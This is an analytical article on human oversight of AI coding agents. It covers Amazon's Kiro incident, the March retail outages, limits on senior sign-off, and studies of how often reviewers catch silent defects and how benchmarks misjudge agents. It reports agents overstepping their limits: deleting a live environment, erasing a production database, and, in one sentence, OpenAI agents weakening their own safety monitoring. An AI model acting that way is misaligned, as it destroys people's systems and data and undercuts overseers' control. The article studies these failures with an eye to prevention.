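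The two accounts of the December incident are more compatible than the public argument suggests. TechTarget's *AWS Kiro 'user error' reflects common AI coding review gap* pointed out that Amazon's statement neither confirmed nor denied that Kiro had deleted a live environment. If it did, the permissions explain how it could delete the environment, but not why it did. Amazon is right that an engineer with the same permissions could have done the same damage by hand, but an engineer would probably have hesitated. Brent Ellis, an analyst quoted in Tech Brew's *A vibe check for AI coding*, argues that human operators understand what they should and should not do, whereas an AI uses whatever it has access to in pursuit of its goal. In another case of agents interpreting their authority too broadly, OpenAI disclosed in October 2026 that agents had taken routine instructions as permission to weaken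 its safety monitoring, according to ABC News' *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring*.

### What the missing controls would have prevented

The Financial Times reported that AWS treated its AI tools as an extension of the engineer and gave them the same permissions. The engineers also didn't need a second person's approval, as they normally would.

If the agent's role had not allowed it to delete the environment, the command would have failed, no matter how sure the agent was or who had approved it. This protection works even if nobody is paying attention at the time. The same control would have helped Alexey Grigorev, an engineer who was using Claude Code to update a website. *An AI agent destroyed this coder's entire database* (Nolan, 2026) reports that a set-up mistake on a new laptop caused the automation to misidentify what was safe to delete, and it erased the live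 site and years of course data. Grigorev recovered the data with help from AWS support. The weakness of narrow permissions is that somebody has to work out beforehand what the agent will need, and some legitimate work involves deleting things.

A second person could have stopped the deletion only if they recognised that the command would cause it, which is hard when the command just runs a script. The approval would also have had to be compulsory, because an engineer with broad enough permissions could otherwise proceed without it.

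Amazon says Kiro has a third safeguard, which is to ask for authorisation before any action by default. Either somebody approved the deletion or somebody had changed the default, and Amazon didn't say which in its statement. Anthropic's testers rarely refused a dangerous command, so an authorisation prompt might not have helped much.

Afterwards, Amazon introduced mandatory peer review for access to production, the live systems that customers use. The Stack noted that the company didn't specify who counts as a peer, or whether the rule covers access for an agent. A colleague who reviews only an engineer's request for access may never see what the agent does with it.

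### The March outages and the disputed rule

In early March, Amazon's retail site had four high-severity incidents in a week, according to Financial Times reporting summarised by Roytburg (2026) in *Amazon puts humans further back in the loop*. One kept shoppers from checking out or seeing prices for six hours. NDTV, drawing on Business Insider's report of internal documents, puts the losses from two of the outages at 120,000 orders on 2 March, when customers saw wrong delivery times, and 6.3 million orders on 5 March.

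A document for the weekly meeting of Amazon's retail technology teams originally listed "GenAI-assisted changes" as a factor in a trend of incidents since the third quarter of 2025. Somebody deleted that reference before the meeting, according to the Financial Times and CNBC. Dave Treadwell, the senior vice-president in charge, acknowledged that best practices for using generative AI were not yet fully established.

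The reported rule comes from an email by Treadwell. *'Proceed with caution'* (Rogelberg, 2026) cites a Financial Times report that he planned to use the meeting partly to introduce new safeguards, including the senior sign-off. Amazon told Fortune, which published the article, that junior and mid-level engineers do not need senior engineers to sign off on AI-assisted changes. In a public statement, Amazon also said that reports of new approval requirements for engineers working with AI tools were false. It said that only one of the outages involved an AI tool and none involved AI-written code. In that case, an engineer had followed bad advice that the tool inferred from an outdated internal wiki.

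Some later commentary overlooks the denial. Wharton's *Governing AI Agents*, for example, presents the senior reviews as Amazon's response and recommends that other companies require them for business-critical changes. It remains unclear whether the rule existed. Treadwell may have proposed a rule that Amazon then dropped, or the newspaper may have misunderstood the email. The role of AI in the outages is also in dispute. Somebody may have deleted the reference because it was wrong, or because it was accurate but embarrassing.

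Canadian Occupational Safety's *Amazon imposes 90 day ‘code safety reset’ after outages* describes a separate measure that temporarily required stricter reviews, more documentation and automated reliability checks for about 335 critical retail systems. NDTV adds that two people had to review each change. These requirements seem to depend on which system an engineer is changing, not on whether the engineer used AI, so Amazon could have imposed them and still truthfully denied having a special rule for AI-assisted work.

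### Would senior sign-off have stopped these outages?

The reported rule on senior sign-off probably doesn't address the biggest problem. Amazon's internal documents attribute the 5 March outage to a change deployed without the formal documentation and approval process. Adding a more senior approver doesn't help if people can skip approval. Business Insider, quoted in Briefly's *Millions of lost orders, website errors, and 'sharp edges'*, reported that in some failures the requirement for two people to authorise a change was "either lacking or bypassed". A deployment system that rejects unapproved changes would address this directly, whoever wrote the change and whatever tool they used.

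The outage that began with the wiki is a better argument for the rule, because a senior engineer might well have known that the page was out of date. But it is unclear whether a change counts as AI-assisted if a person makes it on an AI's advice. If the rule relies on engineers to declare that they used AI, it also gives them a reason not to declare it. Correcting the wiki page would have taken less work than requiring senior sign-off, and would have protected everyone who read the page afterwards, including the agents.

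The rule would have applied in December only if the engineer was junior or mid-level. Seniority is a poor guide to how much damage a mistake can do, though it may be a reasonable guide to who makes mistakes. A senior engineer is at least as dangerous as a junior one if only the senior engineer's agent can delete a live environment. According to InfoQ's *Anthropic Outlines its AI-Powered Code Review Process for Claude Code* (2026), Anthropic's Claude Code team instead bases human approval on the risk of the change, and combines that approval with automated checks and AI reviews.

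### How many engineers can one senior review?

If eight engineers each submit four changes a day and a senior engineer spends 15 minutes on each change, the work takes 8 × 4 × 15 = 480 minutes, which is the senior's entire eight-hour day.

In practice the limit is lower, because changes don't arrive at even intervals. If they arrive at random, every review takes exactly 15 minutes and unfinished work carries over to the next day, queueing theory gives the average wait before a review starts:

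wait = 15 × *ρ* / (2(1 − *ρ*)) minutes,

where *ρ* is the share of the senior's day that the reviews take up.

| Engineers | Reviewing per day | Average wait for a review |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 4 hours | 7.5 minutes |
| 6 | 6 hours | 22.5 minutes |
| 7 | 7 hours | 52.5 minutes |
| 8 | 8 hours | Grows without limit |

Even in the row for seven engineers, the senior has only an hour a day left for anything else. A senior with two hours to review the work of all eight would have less than four minutes per change. Coding agents make the problem worse because they increase the number of changes but not the number of senior engineers. Review backlogs are already common across the industry. Senior engineers also spend time fixing agents' output. In a 2025 survey by the cloud company Fastly, which Nolan cites, nearly 30% of them said that fixing AI output used up most of the time AI had saved, compared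 with 17% of junior developers.

The workload is much more manageable if the senior reviews only changes to critical systems. If these make up one change in eight, the senior would see four a day and could spend 45 minutes on each, for a total of three hours.

### What the signature is for

A company might want a senior engineer's sign-off to catch errors, to make authors more careful, or to have someone to hold responsible. It can achieve one of these without the others.

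Detecting defects needs the most time. David Loker of CodeRabbit, which sells AI code review, told Nolan about AI-generated code that looked perfectly valid and might have passed a quick review, but would have taken down the company's live database. A senior engineer who knows the database might catch such an error in a 15-minute review but miss it in a four-minute one. An experiment with 36 programmers measured how often people find a defect hidden in code that looks finished.

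A sign-off rule can deter careless submissions, since an engineer who expects to have to explain a change to a senior colleague may well read it before submitting it. Many developers apparently don't always do so now. TechTarget reports that in a survey of 1,100 developers by SonarSource, a company that sells code-checking tools, 96% did not trust AI-generated code to be functionally correct, but only 48% always checked it before committing it.

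A company can get much of this effect without reviewing everything. Suppose the senior reviews one change in four, chosen at random. For eight engineers, this takes two hours a day. If an engineer submits four changes in a day without reading them, the chance that the senior reviews at least one is 1 − 0.75⁴ = 68%. But three-quarters of the faulty changes would get no review, so random checks suit work where an occasional error is tolerable. Deterrence can also fail if the engineer leaves the checking to the senior while the senior assumes the engineer has already done it.

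Responsibility is the easiest of the three to obtain, since it takes only a name on a form. In *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019), Madeleine Clare Elish examined what happens when people are responsible for automated systems they barely control. A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. Elish argues that the nearest human operator can similarly absorb the blame for a failure, which protects the technology's reputation. Her cases include the Three Mile Island nuclear accident and the crash of Air France flight 447. A senior engineer who has to sign 32 changes in two hours would be in much the same position. If one caused an outage, the company would know whom to blame, but the engineer would never have had a fair chance to prevent it.

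Quinn (2026), in *2 Ways to Correct the Financial Times at AWS (So Far)*, accuses Amazon of something similar. He argues that it laid off staff, pushed the rest to use AI tools and then blamed them for not supervising the tools properly. The pressure seems to have been real, since Engadget's *13-hour AWS outage reportedly caused by Amazon's own AI tools* mentions a goal of 80% weekly use for Kiro. But the accusation is only partly fair. Amazon put some of the blame for the March outage on its own systems, which had let one team's error spread too far. And the engineer in December may have had real control over the agent. "User error" is a reasonable description if the engineer knew how broad the role was and let Kiro run anyway, but much less so if somebody else had set up the role and the engineer didn't know how broad it was.

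*Amazon rewrites its software engineering playbook* (Bishop, 2026) reports that Amazon revised its guidelines for software engineers in October to emphasise results for customers over how much AI engineers use. This suggests that engineers are responsible for the outcome whichever tools they choose, which is fair if they also have the time and authority to check the work.

The EU's AI Act describes what such authority involves. Article 14 requires providers to design high-risk AI systems so that the people overseeing them can understand what the system can and can't do, notice when it behaves unexpectedly, and interpret its output correctly. Overseers must also be able to disregard or reverse its output, stop it, and stay aware of their own tendency to rely on it too much. The Act originally applied these requirements to most high-risk systems from August 2026. The EU's "digital omnibus",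 a package of amendments that the European Commission proposed in November 2025, moves that date to December 2027, and to August 2028 for AI built into regulated products.

Article 14 covers systems for uses such as hiring and credit scoring, not coding agents as such, so it would not have governed Kiro's work on Cost Explorer, but it is still a useful test for a sign-off rule. A senior engineer who receives a finished change can refuse it but can't stop an agent that has already acted on a live system. With four minutes per change, the engineer could seldom understand the code well enough to know when to refuse.

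## Finished-looking code with a hidden defect: a study of 36 programmers

Programmers often miss what is wrong with a change even when they have plenty of time to look at it. Dissanayake and colleagues ran an experiment in which 36 programmers worked with a coding agent that sometimes handed over faulty code that passed every check. The programmers found and fixed 28 of the 71 defects (39%). Nearly all of them checked the code in some way, but often in ways that could not have exposed the error.

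Each participant did six short Python tasks in two rounds of three. In each task, they asked the agent to write a single function, such as one that totals a member's charges. In each round, the agent's code was correct for one task and visibly broken for another, with failed checks and a comment pointing to the problem. The code for the third task had a silent defect, an error that the automated checks did not reveal. Participants had to pass the checks before handing in their work, but they were warned in the instructions that the checks covered only basic functionality. They could read and edit the code, run it on their own examples and question the agent. One participant never started the last task, so there were 71 silent defects instead of 72.

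### From checking the code to finding the defect

Dissanayake and colleagues traced how far the programmer got in each of the 71 tasks:

| What the programmer did | Tasks |
|---|---|
| Received code with a silent defect | 71 |
| Did some checking beyond the automated checks | 65 |
| Checked something relevant to the task's requirements | 40 |
| Produced evidence that could reveal the defect | 35 |
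| Recognised the defect | 30 |
| Fixed it | 26 |

Programmers fixed two more defects by other routes, which makes 28.

Generic checking, such as rerunning the supplied example or asking the agent to "check" its code without saying what to look for, accounted for 23 of the 43 misses. Programmers fixed the defect in 26 of the 35 tasks where they produced evidence that could reveal it, but in only two of the 36 where they didn't. In the remaining nine tasks with such evidence, the programmer failed to see what it meant in five, and recognised the defect but didn't manage to fix it in four.

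The billing task shows why the choice of test matters so much. The agent had to total each member's charges from records marked as approved, refunded or cancelled. Its faulty code treated a refund like a cancellation, ignoring it instead of subtracting it. With invented amounts, three possible tests would give these results:

| Test records | Correct total | Faulty code's total |
|---|---|---|
| A $40 approved charge | $40 | $40 |
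| A $40 approved charge and a $15 cancelled charge | $40 | $40 |
| A $40 approved charge and a $40 refund | $0 | $40 |

Rerunning the supplied example only repeats a case the faulty code already gets right. Testing a cancelled charge is more sensible, because the requirements mention cancellations, but the code handles those correctly too. Only a test with a refund can expose the error. A refund equal to the charge is especially useful because the answer must be zero, so the programmer can see that $40 is wrong without doing arithmetic.

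To think of that test, a programmer has to ask which requirement the existing examples leave out. One participant did this in another task. They noticed that the supplied example never tested whether the code ignored capital letters, and said, "When I tested that requirement myself, it failed." Another mostly copied the instructions and asked the agent to handle edge cases, which left the agent to decide what might go wrong.

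### Some defects are much harder to find

The catch rate varied enormously between tasks, while confidence hardly varied:

| Task | Silent defect | Found and fixed | Average confidence (out of 5) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Billing | Ignores refunds | 9 of 12 | 4.50 |
| Class tags | Keeps duplicates that differ only in capital letters | 6 of 12 | 3.83 |
| Waiting list | Keeps a member's first-listed request, not the earliest | 5 of 11 | 4.27 |
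| Equipment status | Keeps a machine's first-listed reading, not the latest | 4 of 12 | 4.00 |
| Attendance | Leaves out members' further classes after their first | 3 of 12 | 4.08 |
| Room schedule | Merges classes that run back to back | 1 of 12 | 4.08 |

The code for the room schedule is wrong by one character. It uses "less than or equal to" where it should use "less than", which matters only when one class ends at the exact minute the next begins. The 39% is an average over six defects that the researchers chose, and a different six could have given a very different figure.

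This variation also limits how much a second reviewer can help. If two programmers like these reviewed the same code separately and either could stop it, they would catch about 59% of the six defects on average, up from 39% for one programmer. The catch rate would rise from 75% to 94% for the billing defect, but only from 8% to 16% for the room schedule, because the second person would probably miss the same thing as the first. A company that requires two approvals, as Amazon reportedly did for its critical retail systems, should expect the least help with the defects that people find hardest to see.

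### Confidence, effort and skill

After 34 of the 43 misses (79%), the programmer rated their confidence that the solution met every requirement at 4 or 5 out of 5. Those ratings were too high for defective code, but the average rating across all tasks may have been fairly accurate. If all the other tasks ended with correct code, about 80% of the final solutions were right, so a programmer who had no idea which tasks hid a defect could reasonably have been fairly confident about each one.

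Programmers were almost as confident when they had missed the defect as when they had fixed it. Their confidence averaged 4.30 after a fix and 4.12 after a miss in the first round, and 4.22 and 3.94 in the second. A manager would have learned very little by asking these programmers whether they were sure.

Asking participants how thoroughly they had checked would have been somewhat more useful. Sixteen participants fixed one silent defect and missed the other, and they rated their checking 0.93 points higher on the task where they succeeded. But a rating is useful only when compared with the same person's other ratings, since some people call everything they do thorough. Finding a bug may also make people feel they were thorough.

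Participants spent an average of 10.8 minutes on tasks where they resolved the defect and 5.8 minutes where they didn't. Some of the extra time must have gone into the repair, so the figures don't show that five more minutes of review would have found the missed defects. Successful participants also spent a larger share of the task without typing (62% against 43%), which is consistent with stopping to read and think. Eye tracking and heart-rate measurements did not reliably predict who would find a defect.

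Programming skill seemed to help. The six self-described beginners resolved 17% of their silent defects, the 23 intermediate programmers 39% and the seven advanced programmers 57%. The beginner and advanced groups were very small, though, and the correlation only just reached statistical significance. People who often delegated long tasks to AI were not detectably better at finding defects in its work, or more thorough.

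### Better results after feedback

After participants saw how their first three solutions had done, their catch rate rose from 28% in the first round to 51% in the second. They did some extra checking on about 92% of tasks in both rounds, but they checked better in the second, and the share of tasks in which they recognised the defect rose from 31% to 54%.

Feedback is a likely explanation, and it fits the tentative finding by Berger and colleagues that human-AI teams do better when people learn which answers were right. But every participant received feedback, so practice could also explain the gain. Seeing their results also gave participants a reason to expect tricks, and programmers at work seldom get such a clear warning. One participant, who had felt sure of all three tasks but failed one, concluded that there "might be a trap in the questions" and checked more carefully from then on.

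A visible failure may also make people more careful, but perhaps only briefly. Participants resolved 12 of 24 silent defects that came straight after a visibly broken task, but only 1 of 11 when one correct task came in between. Dissanayake and colleagues suggest that a single success may restore trust, though they call the evidence suggestive.

The contrast is weaker evidence than it looks. The 11 tasks came from only six people. Participants who met the silent defect before the visible failure resolved about 39%. If alertness had simply worn off, the catch rate should have fallen back to roughly that level, not to 9%. Chance, or something about those six people, probably accounts for part of the drop.

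### Does the 39% apply to real work?

Real changes are usually much larger than a single function, which makes defects harder to find. Programmers at work also have less reason to be suspicious than participants in a study where one task in three hides a defect. But they usually know their own project and have to live with the result, whereas one participant admitted trying less hard because the tasks "felt low stakes". It is hard to say whether these differences would raise or lower the figure overall.

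The experiment also had no human-written code for comparison, so it can't show that an agent's mistakes are harder to find than a colleague's. Dissanayake and colleagues report how often participants caught defects, but not how often they rejected or spoiled correct code.

Kaufman, Murali and colleagues (2026), in *Programmers Are Poor and Overconfident Judges of LLM-Generated Assertions*, measured how accurately programmers judge AI-written assertions and how confident they are in their judgments. An assertion is a line of code that states something that must be true and raises an error if it isn't. The researchers showed 86 Python programmers, two-thirds of them professionals, short functions with AI-written assertions about the functions' results, and asked whether each assertion was right. The programmers accepted 74% of the correct assertions but rejected only 49% of the incorrect ones.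 They were about as confident when judging incorrect assertions as when judging correct ones.

One function returned the elements common to two lists, each listed once. Given [1, 1, 2] and [1, 4], it correctly returned a single 1, but the faulty assertion required the 1 to appear twice. Only 10% of the participants who saw this assertion rejected it.

The programmers caught 49% of the wrong assertions and refused 26% of the correct ones, so their approval is weak evidence that an assertion is correct. If half of the assertions are wrong before review, 41% of the approved ones will be wrong. If 10% are wrong before review, approval reduces that share only to about 7%.

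People seem to have struggled to find a case where a plausible statement fails, much as in the billing task. Inattention can't fully explain the errors, because judging the assertions was the entire task and each one was only about a line long. People who accepted an incorrect assertion had spent an average of 97 seconds on it.

Plain-language explanations of the assertions didn't improve accuracy. Explanations that left out part of what an assertion required made programmers more confident than having no explanation, and less accurate than having a complete one. This is a concern for anyone who relies on the agent's own summary of its work. Kaufman and colleagues also found no sign that experience or Python skill predicted accuracy, which is a reason to be cautious about the benefit of skill in the smaller experiment.

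### Understanding and fatigue

A person who hasn't written the code may also understand it less well. In *(Im)Paired Programming*, Balepur, Baumler and colleagues (2026) had 54 computer science students build a web game similar to noughts and crosses. One group used an agent that edited the code directly, while the other used a chatbot that gave only short, generic snippets, so they had to write or adapt the code themselves. The agent group finished faster and met more of the requirements, but did much worse on questions about their own code. When both groups had to add features without the agent, the agent group's lead mostly disappeared.

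Reviewing the agent's edits may have helped a little. The seven students who accepted changes file by file answered 78% of the questions correctly, compared with 62% for the six who let edits through automatically. But the seven already knew more about web programming, and even they scored below the chatbot group's average. Balepur and colleagues measured understanding, not how many defects people found, so the study is only indirect evidence about review. It suggests that reading a change is a poor substitute for writing it as a way to understand the code, which matters most when somebody has to repair the code later.

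Checking also takes effort, which may add up over a day. Fan, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *When Help Hurts*, had 60 people do three Python tasks with AI suggestions in the code, a chat window, a structured form for prompts, or no AI. The AI reduced workload, saved time and improved correctness. But stress and fatigue rose from task to task, and an index of verification work, which combined failures, pauses, rewriting and switching between windows, partly accounted for the rise. If checking contributed to the rise, a person could find each task easier and still end the session more tired. The index may also reflect how much trouble someone was having in general, so the cause isn't certain.

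*Feeling Easier, Working Harder* (2026) reports that AI help increased workload, regardless of the size of the code or the person's experience. The two results are less contradictory than they seem, because people in that experiment had to understand existing code. The AI saved them no writing, and they also had to compare its answers with their own reading. A reviewer who asks an AI to explain a pull request is in much the same position.

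### Professional reviewers

The largest experiment with professionals concerns bias more than detection. In *Where AI Use Is Normalized, Author Seniority but Not AI Disclosure Biases Code Review*, Butler, Murphy-Hill and colleagues (2026) had 447 Microsoft engineers review the same four pieces of code, three of which had deliberate bugs. The engineers' ratings didn't change when they were told that the code's author had used AI, but they rated identical code as slightly better, more readable and more secure when told that its author was a principal engineer rather than a beginner.

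Butler and colleagues don't report how many bugs the engineers found. But some engineers left no comments even on the buggy code, and partway through the study the researchers began to require at least one. The code author's seniority did not affect the number of comments, so it isn't clear that the bias would change which defects reviewers catch.

Many developers say they treat AI-written code more strictly. In *Plausible Is Not Enough* (Rahman, Alam and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 239 practitioners, 61% said they require more evidence before approving an AI-written pull request. If doubts remained, 44% said they would block an AI-written pull request, compared with 19% for a human-written one.

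An experiment on actual decisions found no such strictness. In *The effect of complexity and provenance on code review decisions*, Singh, Sovrano and colleagues (2026) asked 385 people to review a change and accept or reject a proposed revision to it. The label "human" or "AI" had no detectable effect, but people accepted incorrect revisions more often when the code was complicated. Review was therefore less reliable on complicated code, where it is presumably most needed.

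Security flaws are often silent defects, because a program with a security hole can still do everything its users ask. In 14 coding sessions described in *From Preventive to Reactive* (2026), only two participants caught security problems that the task hadn't mentioned. One saw that the AI's code took the user's identity from the incoming request, which would let anyone edit another person's profile. The other asked the AI whether there were further security concerns, and it named a kind of attack that the participant hadn't considered. Asking about a specific kind of risk can evidently be more useful than asking for a general check of the code. The other 12 participants either didn't review for security or were satisfied with code that still had holes. Two in 14 is only a rough indication of the catch rate, because there were so few sessions and different people faced different flaws.

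Some evidence favours careful human review. *Why Johnny Can't Vibe* (2026) surveyed 116 developers, and only a quarter said they read every line of AI-written code before running it. The more carefully developers said they read, the less often they reported accepting code that later turned out to have a bug (a correlation of −0.53). However, both answers come from the same person's memory. Careless readers may also have more bugs they never discovered, which would make the true link stronger.

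*Human-AI Synergy in Agentic Code Review* (Zhong, Noei and colleagues, 2026) reports that developers in real projects adopted 56.5% of the code suggestions from human reviewers but only 16.6% of those from AI reviewers. Human reviewers seem to offer something developers value, though a colleague's suggestion is also harder to ignore than a machine's.

Giving human reviewers an AI-written review to start from has not clearly made them better at finding serious defects. *Deep Learning-based Code Reviews* (2024) describes an experiment in which 29 professional developers reviewed programs with and without one. According to the summary in *(When) Should a Software Factory be Lights-off?* (2026), the AI's review led them to find more minor issues, but it didn't increase the number of serious ones they found or save them time. It also shifted their attention, which could be a disadvantage if the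 worst defect is somewhere the AI's review doesn't cover. AI reviewers have improved a great deal since 2024, so a better one might now point people to serious defects too.

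## Passing the tests and being merged: the judgement of project maintainers

Software projects usually use both automated tests and a maintainer's review to decide whether a change is done, rather than relying on one programmer's reading. The two often give different results. When maintainers of three well-known projects reviewed AI-written changes that had passed a benchmark's tests, they would have merged fewer than half. But they also rejected about a third of the human-written changes their projects had already merged, so their judgement is also an imperfect measure of whether a change is done.

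### How SWE-bench Verified decides that a task is done

A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks for comparing AI models. SWE-bench Verified, which OpenAI helped create in 2024, became a standard benchmark for coding agents. Its 500 tasks come from 12 open-source Python projects, and each starts from a real issue, such as a bug report, that a person has since resolved. Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified* explains that the model gets the project's code and a description of the issue, then changes the code. The benchmark then runs tests on the result. According to OpenAI, the model does not see these tests.

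The benchmark uses two sets of tests (Dataconomy, 2024). "Fail to pass" tests fail on the old code and should pass once the agent has resolved the issue. "Pass to pass" tests already pass and should keep passing. The task counts as done if every test in both sets passes.

For the slow billing page, a "fail to pass" test might load the page with 10,000 invoices and require an answer within half a second. The "pass to pass" tests would include the existing checks on customers' totals. The agent's faulty query would pass both sets, because the test data includes none of the customers the query drops.

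*SWE-Proof* (2026) suggests that such gaps are common. It took patches (sets of code changes) that had passed all of SWE-bench Verified's tests and had an automated auditor write new ones. A new test counted only if the agent's patch failed it and the original human fix passed it. The auditor found such a test for 26.8% of the patches. Some of those patches may still have been acceptable, since a patch can differ from the human fix on inputs that don't matter in practice. An earlier study, *Are "Solved Issues" in SWE-bench Really Solved Correctly?* (2025), found that the original SWE-bench ran only the test files that the human fix had changed, so it could miss what a patch broke elsewhere in the project.

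More tests would help catch wrong behaviour, but they wouldn't show whether the next programmer can understand the code. The August 2025 *Research Update* from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, examines this problem using 18 tasks from two large open-source projects. An agent using Claude 3.7 Sonnet passed the human-written tests in 38% of its attempts. METR's staff then reviewed 15 of the agent's changes and judged none of them ready to merge.

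Only four of those 15 had passed the tests. One of the four still had a fault in its core function, all four lacked adequate tests of their own, and three had poor documentation. METR guessed that a person would need 26 minutes on average to fix one of these four, compared with the 1.3 hours the original developers took on an average task. But METR's staff didn't maintain either project, and both have unusually high standards.

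### What maintainers made of changes that had passed

For a larger study, METR (2026) recruited four maintainers, people who do make these decisions. Two work on scikit-learn, a machine-learning library, one on the documentation tool Sphinx, and one on the testing tool pytest. They reviewed 296 AI-written pull requests from five models, along with 47 human-written changes that the projects had merged. METR didn't tell them who or what had written each change. They either accepted each one or asked for changes, as they would in their normal work.

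The maintainers' adjusted merge rate averaged 24.2 percentage points below the test scores. METR adjusts the rate because the maintainers accepted only 68% of the human-written changes, even though those had already been merged. To avoid penalizing models for the same strictness, it treats 68% as full marks. If maintainers would merge 34% of a model's changes, the model's adjusted score is 34 / 68 = 50%.

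The unadjusted gap is 34.9 points, which is 10.7 points wider. Dividing a merge rate *m* by 0.68 raises it by 10.7 points only if *m* is about 23%, so the averages for the five models must have been roughly these:

| Measure | Average |
|---|---|
| Passed the tests | 58% |
| Maintainers would merge | 23% |
| Maintainers would merge, adjusted | 33% |

The maintainers gave a main reason for each refusal. Some code didn't resolve the issue or had a bug, and some resolved it but broke something else. Other code worked, but its quality was too low, for example because it was long-winded or ignored the project's conventions.

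The reasons changes fell short varied from model to model. Claude 3.7 Sonnet passed many more tests than Claude 3.5 Sonnet, but maintainers also found more faults in the core function of the changes that passed. With Claude Opus 4, many changes that would previously have failed the tests passed them and fell short only on quality. Claude Sonnet 4.5 improved mostly on quality, where GPT-5 was much weaker than Anthropic's models.

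Maintainers' minor complaints can't explain most of the gap between the test scores and their own judgements. When METR also counted a change as a success if a maintainer rated it more than 80% of the way to being mergeable, the adjusted scores were still only about half the test scores.

### How consistent is a maintainer's verdict?

If the projects were right to merge all 47 human-written changes, these maintainers wrongly rejected 32% of them, which is a high rate for experts judging work on their own projects.

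Inconsistency explains only part of the disagreement. The issues were old, and a project's standards can rise over the years. The original reviewers could also run the tests and discuss the change with its author, and some of the original merges may have been mistakes. METR can't separate these explanations, because it divided the scikit-learn changes between the two maintainers instead of giving both the same ones. Most of the disagreement seems to be about finishing touches, since the maintainers rated about 85% of the human-written changes as at least 80% of the way to mergeable.

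The 68% acceptance rate is also a rough estimate, because it is based on 47 changes. The true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 54% to 80%, which would put the adjusted gap between about 16 and 29 points. METR's error margins don't include this uncertainty. The gap remains across this range, but reporting it as 24.2 points overstates how precisely its size is known.

The adjustment also corrects for only one kind of mistake. It allows for maintainers who refuse good changes but assumes that they never accept bad ones. Suppose they accept 68% of good changes and 10% of bad ones, and would merge 34% of a model's work. The share of good changes *q* then satisfies

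0.68*q* + 0.10(1 − *q*) = 0.34,

which gives *q* = 41%, not 50%. Programmers miss many silent defects, so some wrong approvals seem likely, and METR's adjustment may therefore be generous to the models.

The adjusted gap was 18 points for scikit-learn, 23 for Sphinx and 43 for pytest. Since one person reviewed all the pytest changes, we can't tell whether pytest is a stricter project or just had a stricter reviewer.

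Outside experiments, whether a change is merged also depends on who submitted it. In *Let's Make Every Pull Request Meaningful*, Yoshioka, Monno and colleagues (2026) analysed 40,214 pull requests by people and agents. For both groups, the submitter's attributes were the dominant influence on whether a project merged the change. This could be reasonable, because experienced contributors probably submit better code, or it could be a bias towards senior authors, like the one among the Microsoft engineers.

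### One attempt, with models that are now old

The newest model in METR's study was Claude Sonnet 4.5, from September 2025, so the 24-point gap describes only models released up to then. METR found weak evidence that merge rates were rising more slowly than test scores, but the difference was not statistically significant when METR included only models that were the best available at their release. The study therefore doesn't show whether the gap has since grown or closed.

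The agents also had only one attempt and no feedback, whereas a human contributor usually revises a change after the maintainer's comments. METR thinks better prompting could fix many of the quality problems, and it doesn't claim to have found a basic limit on what agents can do. The maintainers also worked under artificial conditions. They couldn't run the tests or the usual style checks, although METR told them that the changes had passed an automated grader. METR also asked the maintainers to overlook missing tests, which favoured the agents.

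Agents do much better in real projects. *Where Do AI Coding Agents Fail?* (2026) covers 33,596 pull requests from five agents, and its counts imply that projects merged about 71% of them. The rate was 84% for documentation, 64% for bug fixes and 55% for performance improvements such as the billing query. The rates are probably higher partly because a developer can correct or discard the agent's work before anybody else sees it. Some maintainers may also merge agents' work without looking closely.

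A refusal does not always mean that the code is bad. *Why Are AI Agent Involved Pull Requests (Fix-Related) Remain Unmerged?* (2026) examined 8,106 fixes involving agents. Of those that projects closed without merging, 22.1% were closed because another pull request had already resolved the issue, 18.1% because tests failed, and 15.3% because the fix was incorrect or incomplete.

Maintainers' standards may also be changing. *How Do AI Coding Agents Contribute to Software Development?* (2026) reports that merge rates for several kinds of agent work have fallen over time, and lists stricter review and changing expectations among the possible causes. If maintainers are becoming stricter, merge rates could fall even if agents aren't getting worse.

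### When the tests reject good work

Tests can also fail good code. Suppose the programmer who originally fixed the billing page put the new query in a function called "fast_totals", and the hidden test calls that function by name. An agent that writes an equally good function called "customer_totals" will fail, even though the issue never mentioned the name "fast_totals".

In February 2026, OpenAI announced that it would stop using SWE-bench Verified to measure its best models. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes an audit of 27.6% of the tasks, chosen because models often failed them. At least 59.4% of the audited tasks, or about 82 of the benchmark's 500 tasks (16%), had tests that reject working solutions. Epoch AI had earlier estimated that 5% to 10% of tasks were flawed, partly because three people had checked each task before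 it was included. The leading models could also reproduce some of the original fixes from memory, so a high score partly reflected what they had seen in training.

METR found only one issue out of 27 where the tests rejected a patch that a maintainer would accept. This is compatible with OpenAI's result, since OpenAI deliberately looked at the tasks that models failed, and 27 issues are too few to rule out a rate of 16%.

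OpenAI recommended another benchmark, SWE-Bench Pro, but withdrew the recommendation after auditing that benchmark as well. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimates that about 30% of the benchmark's tasks are broken. Some tests are too strict, some check for requirements missing from the prompt, and others check so little that an incomplete fix passes. Some prompts also point the model towards the wrong behaviour.

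Over eight months, the best score on SWE-Bench Pro's 731 public tasks rose from 23.3% to 80.3%. If 30% of the tasks are broken, solving every sound task would earn only 70%, so the top model must have passed at least a third of the broken ones. It could have passed them because the tests were thin, because it remembered the original fix or because it guessed what a strict test required, so part of its score doesn't measure good work.

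The audit also shows how hard it is for experts to agree on what makes a test fair. An automated filter flagged 286 suspicious tasks for two separate reviews. AI agents supervised by a researcher found 200 of the tasks broken. Experienced engineers, five to a task, found 249 broken and sent their disagreements for further review. The reviews differed most over thin tests, which the engineers named as the most common problem for 9.4% of the benchmark's tasks and the agents for 4.1%.

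### Turning maintainers' standards into criteria

FrontierCode, a benchmark from June 2026, tries to measure directly whether a maintainer would merge a change. Its maker, Cognition, sells the coding agent Devin, so the company has a commercial interest in how people judge such agents. Lu, Pan and colleagues (2026) describe in *Introducing FrontierCode* how maintainers of 36 open-source projects turned their standards into criteria for 150 tasks, spending more than 40 hours on each task. The prompts are short, and the agent has to work out the rest from the code and the project's guidelines.

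| What the maintainer wants | How FrontierCode checks it |
|---|---|
| The change solves the problem | Hidden tests, which a model can adapt to the names the agent chose |
| Nothing else breaks, and the code meets the formatting rules | Commands that must run without an error |
| The agent's own tests are meaningful | The tests must fail on the old code |
| The change touches only what it needs to | Limits on files and changed lines, sometimes with a model's judgement |
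| The code is readable and follows the project's conventions | A model compares it with written instructions |

The maintainers marked some criteria as blockers. A change that fails any blocker scores zero. Otherwise its score is the weighted share of all the criteria that it meets.

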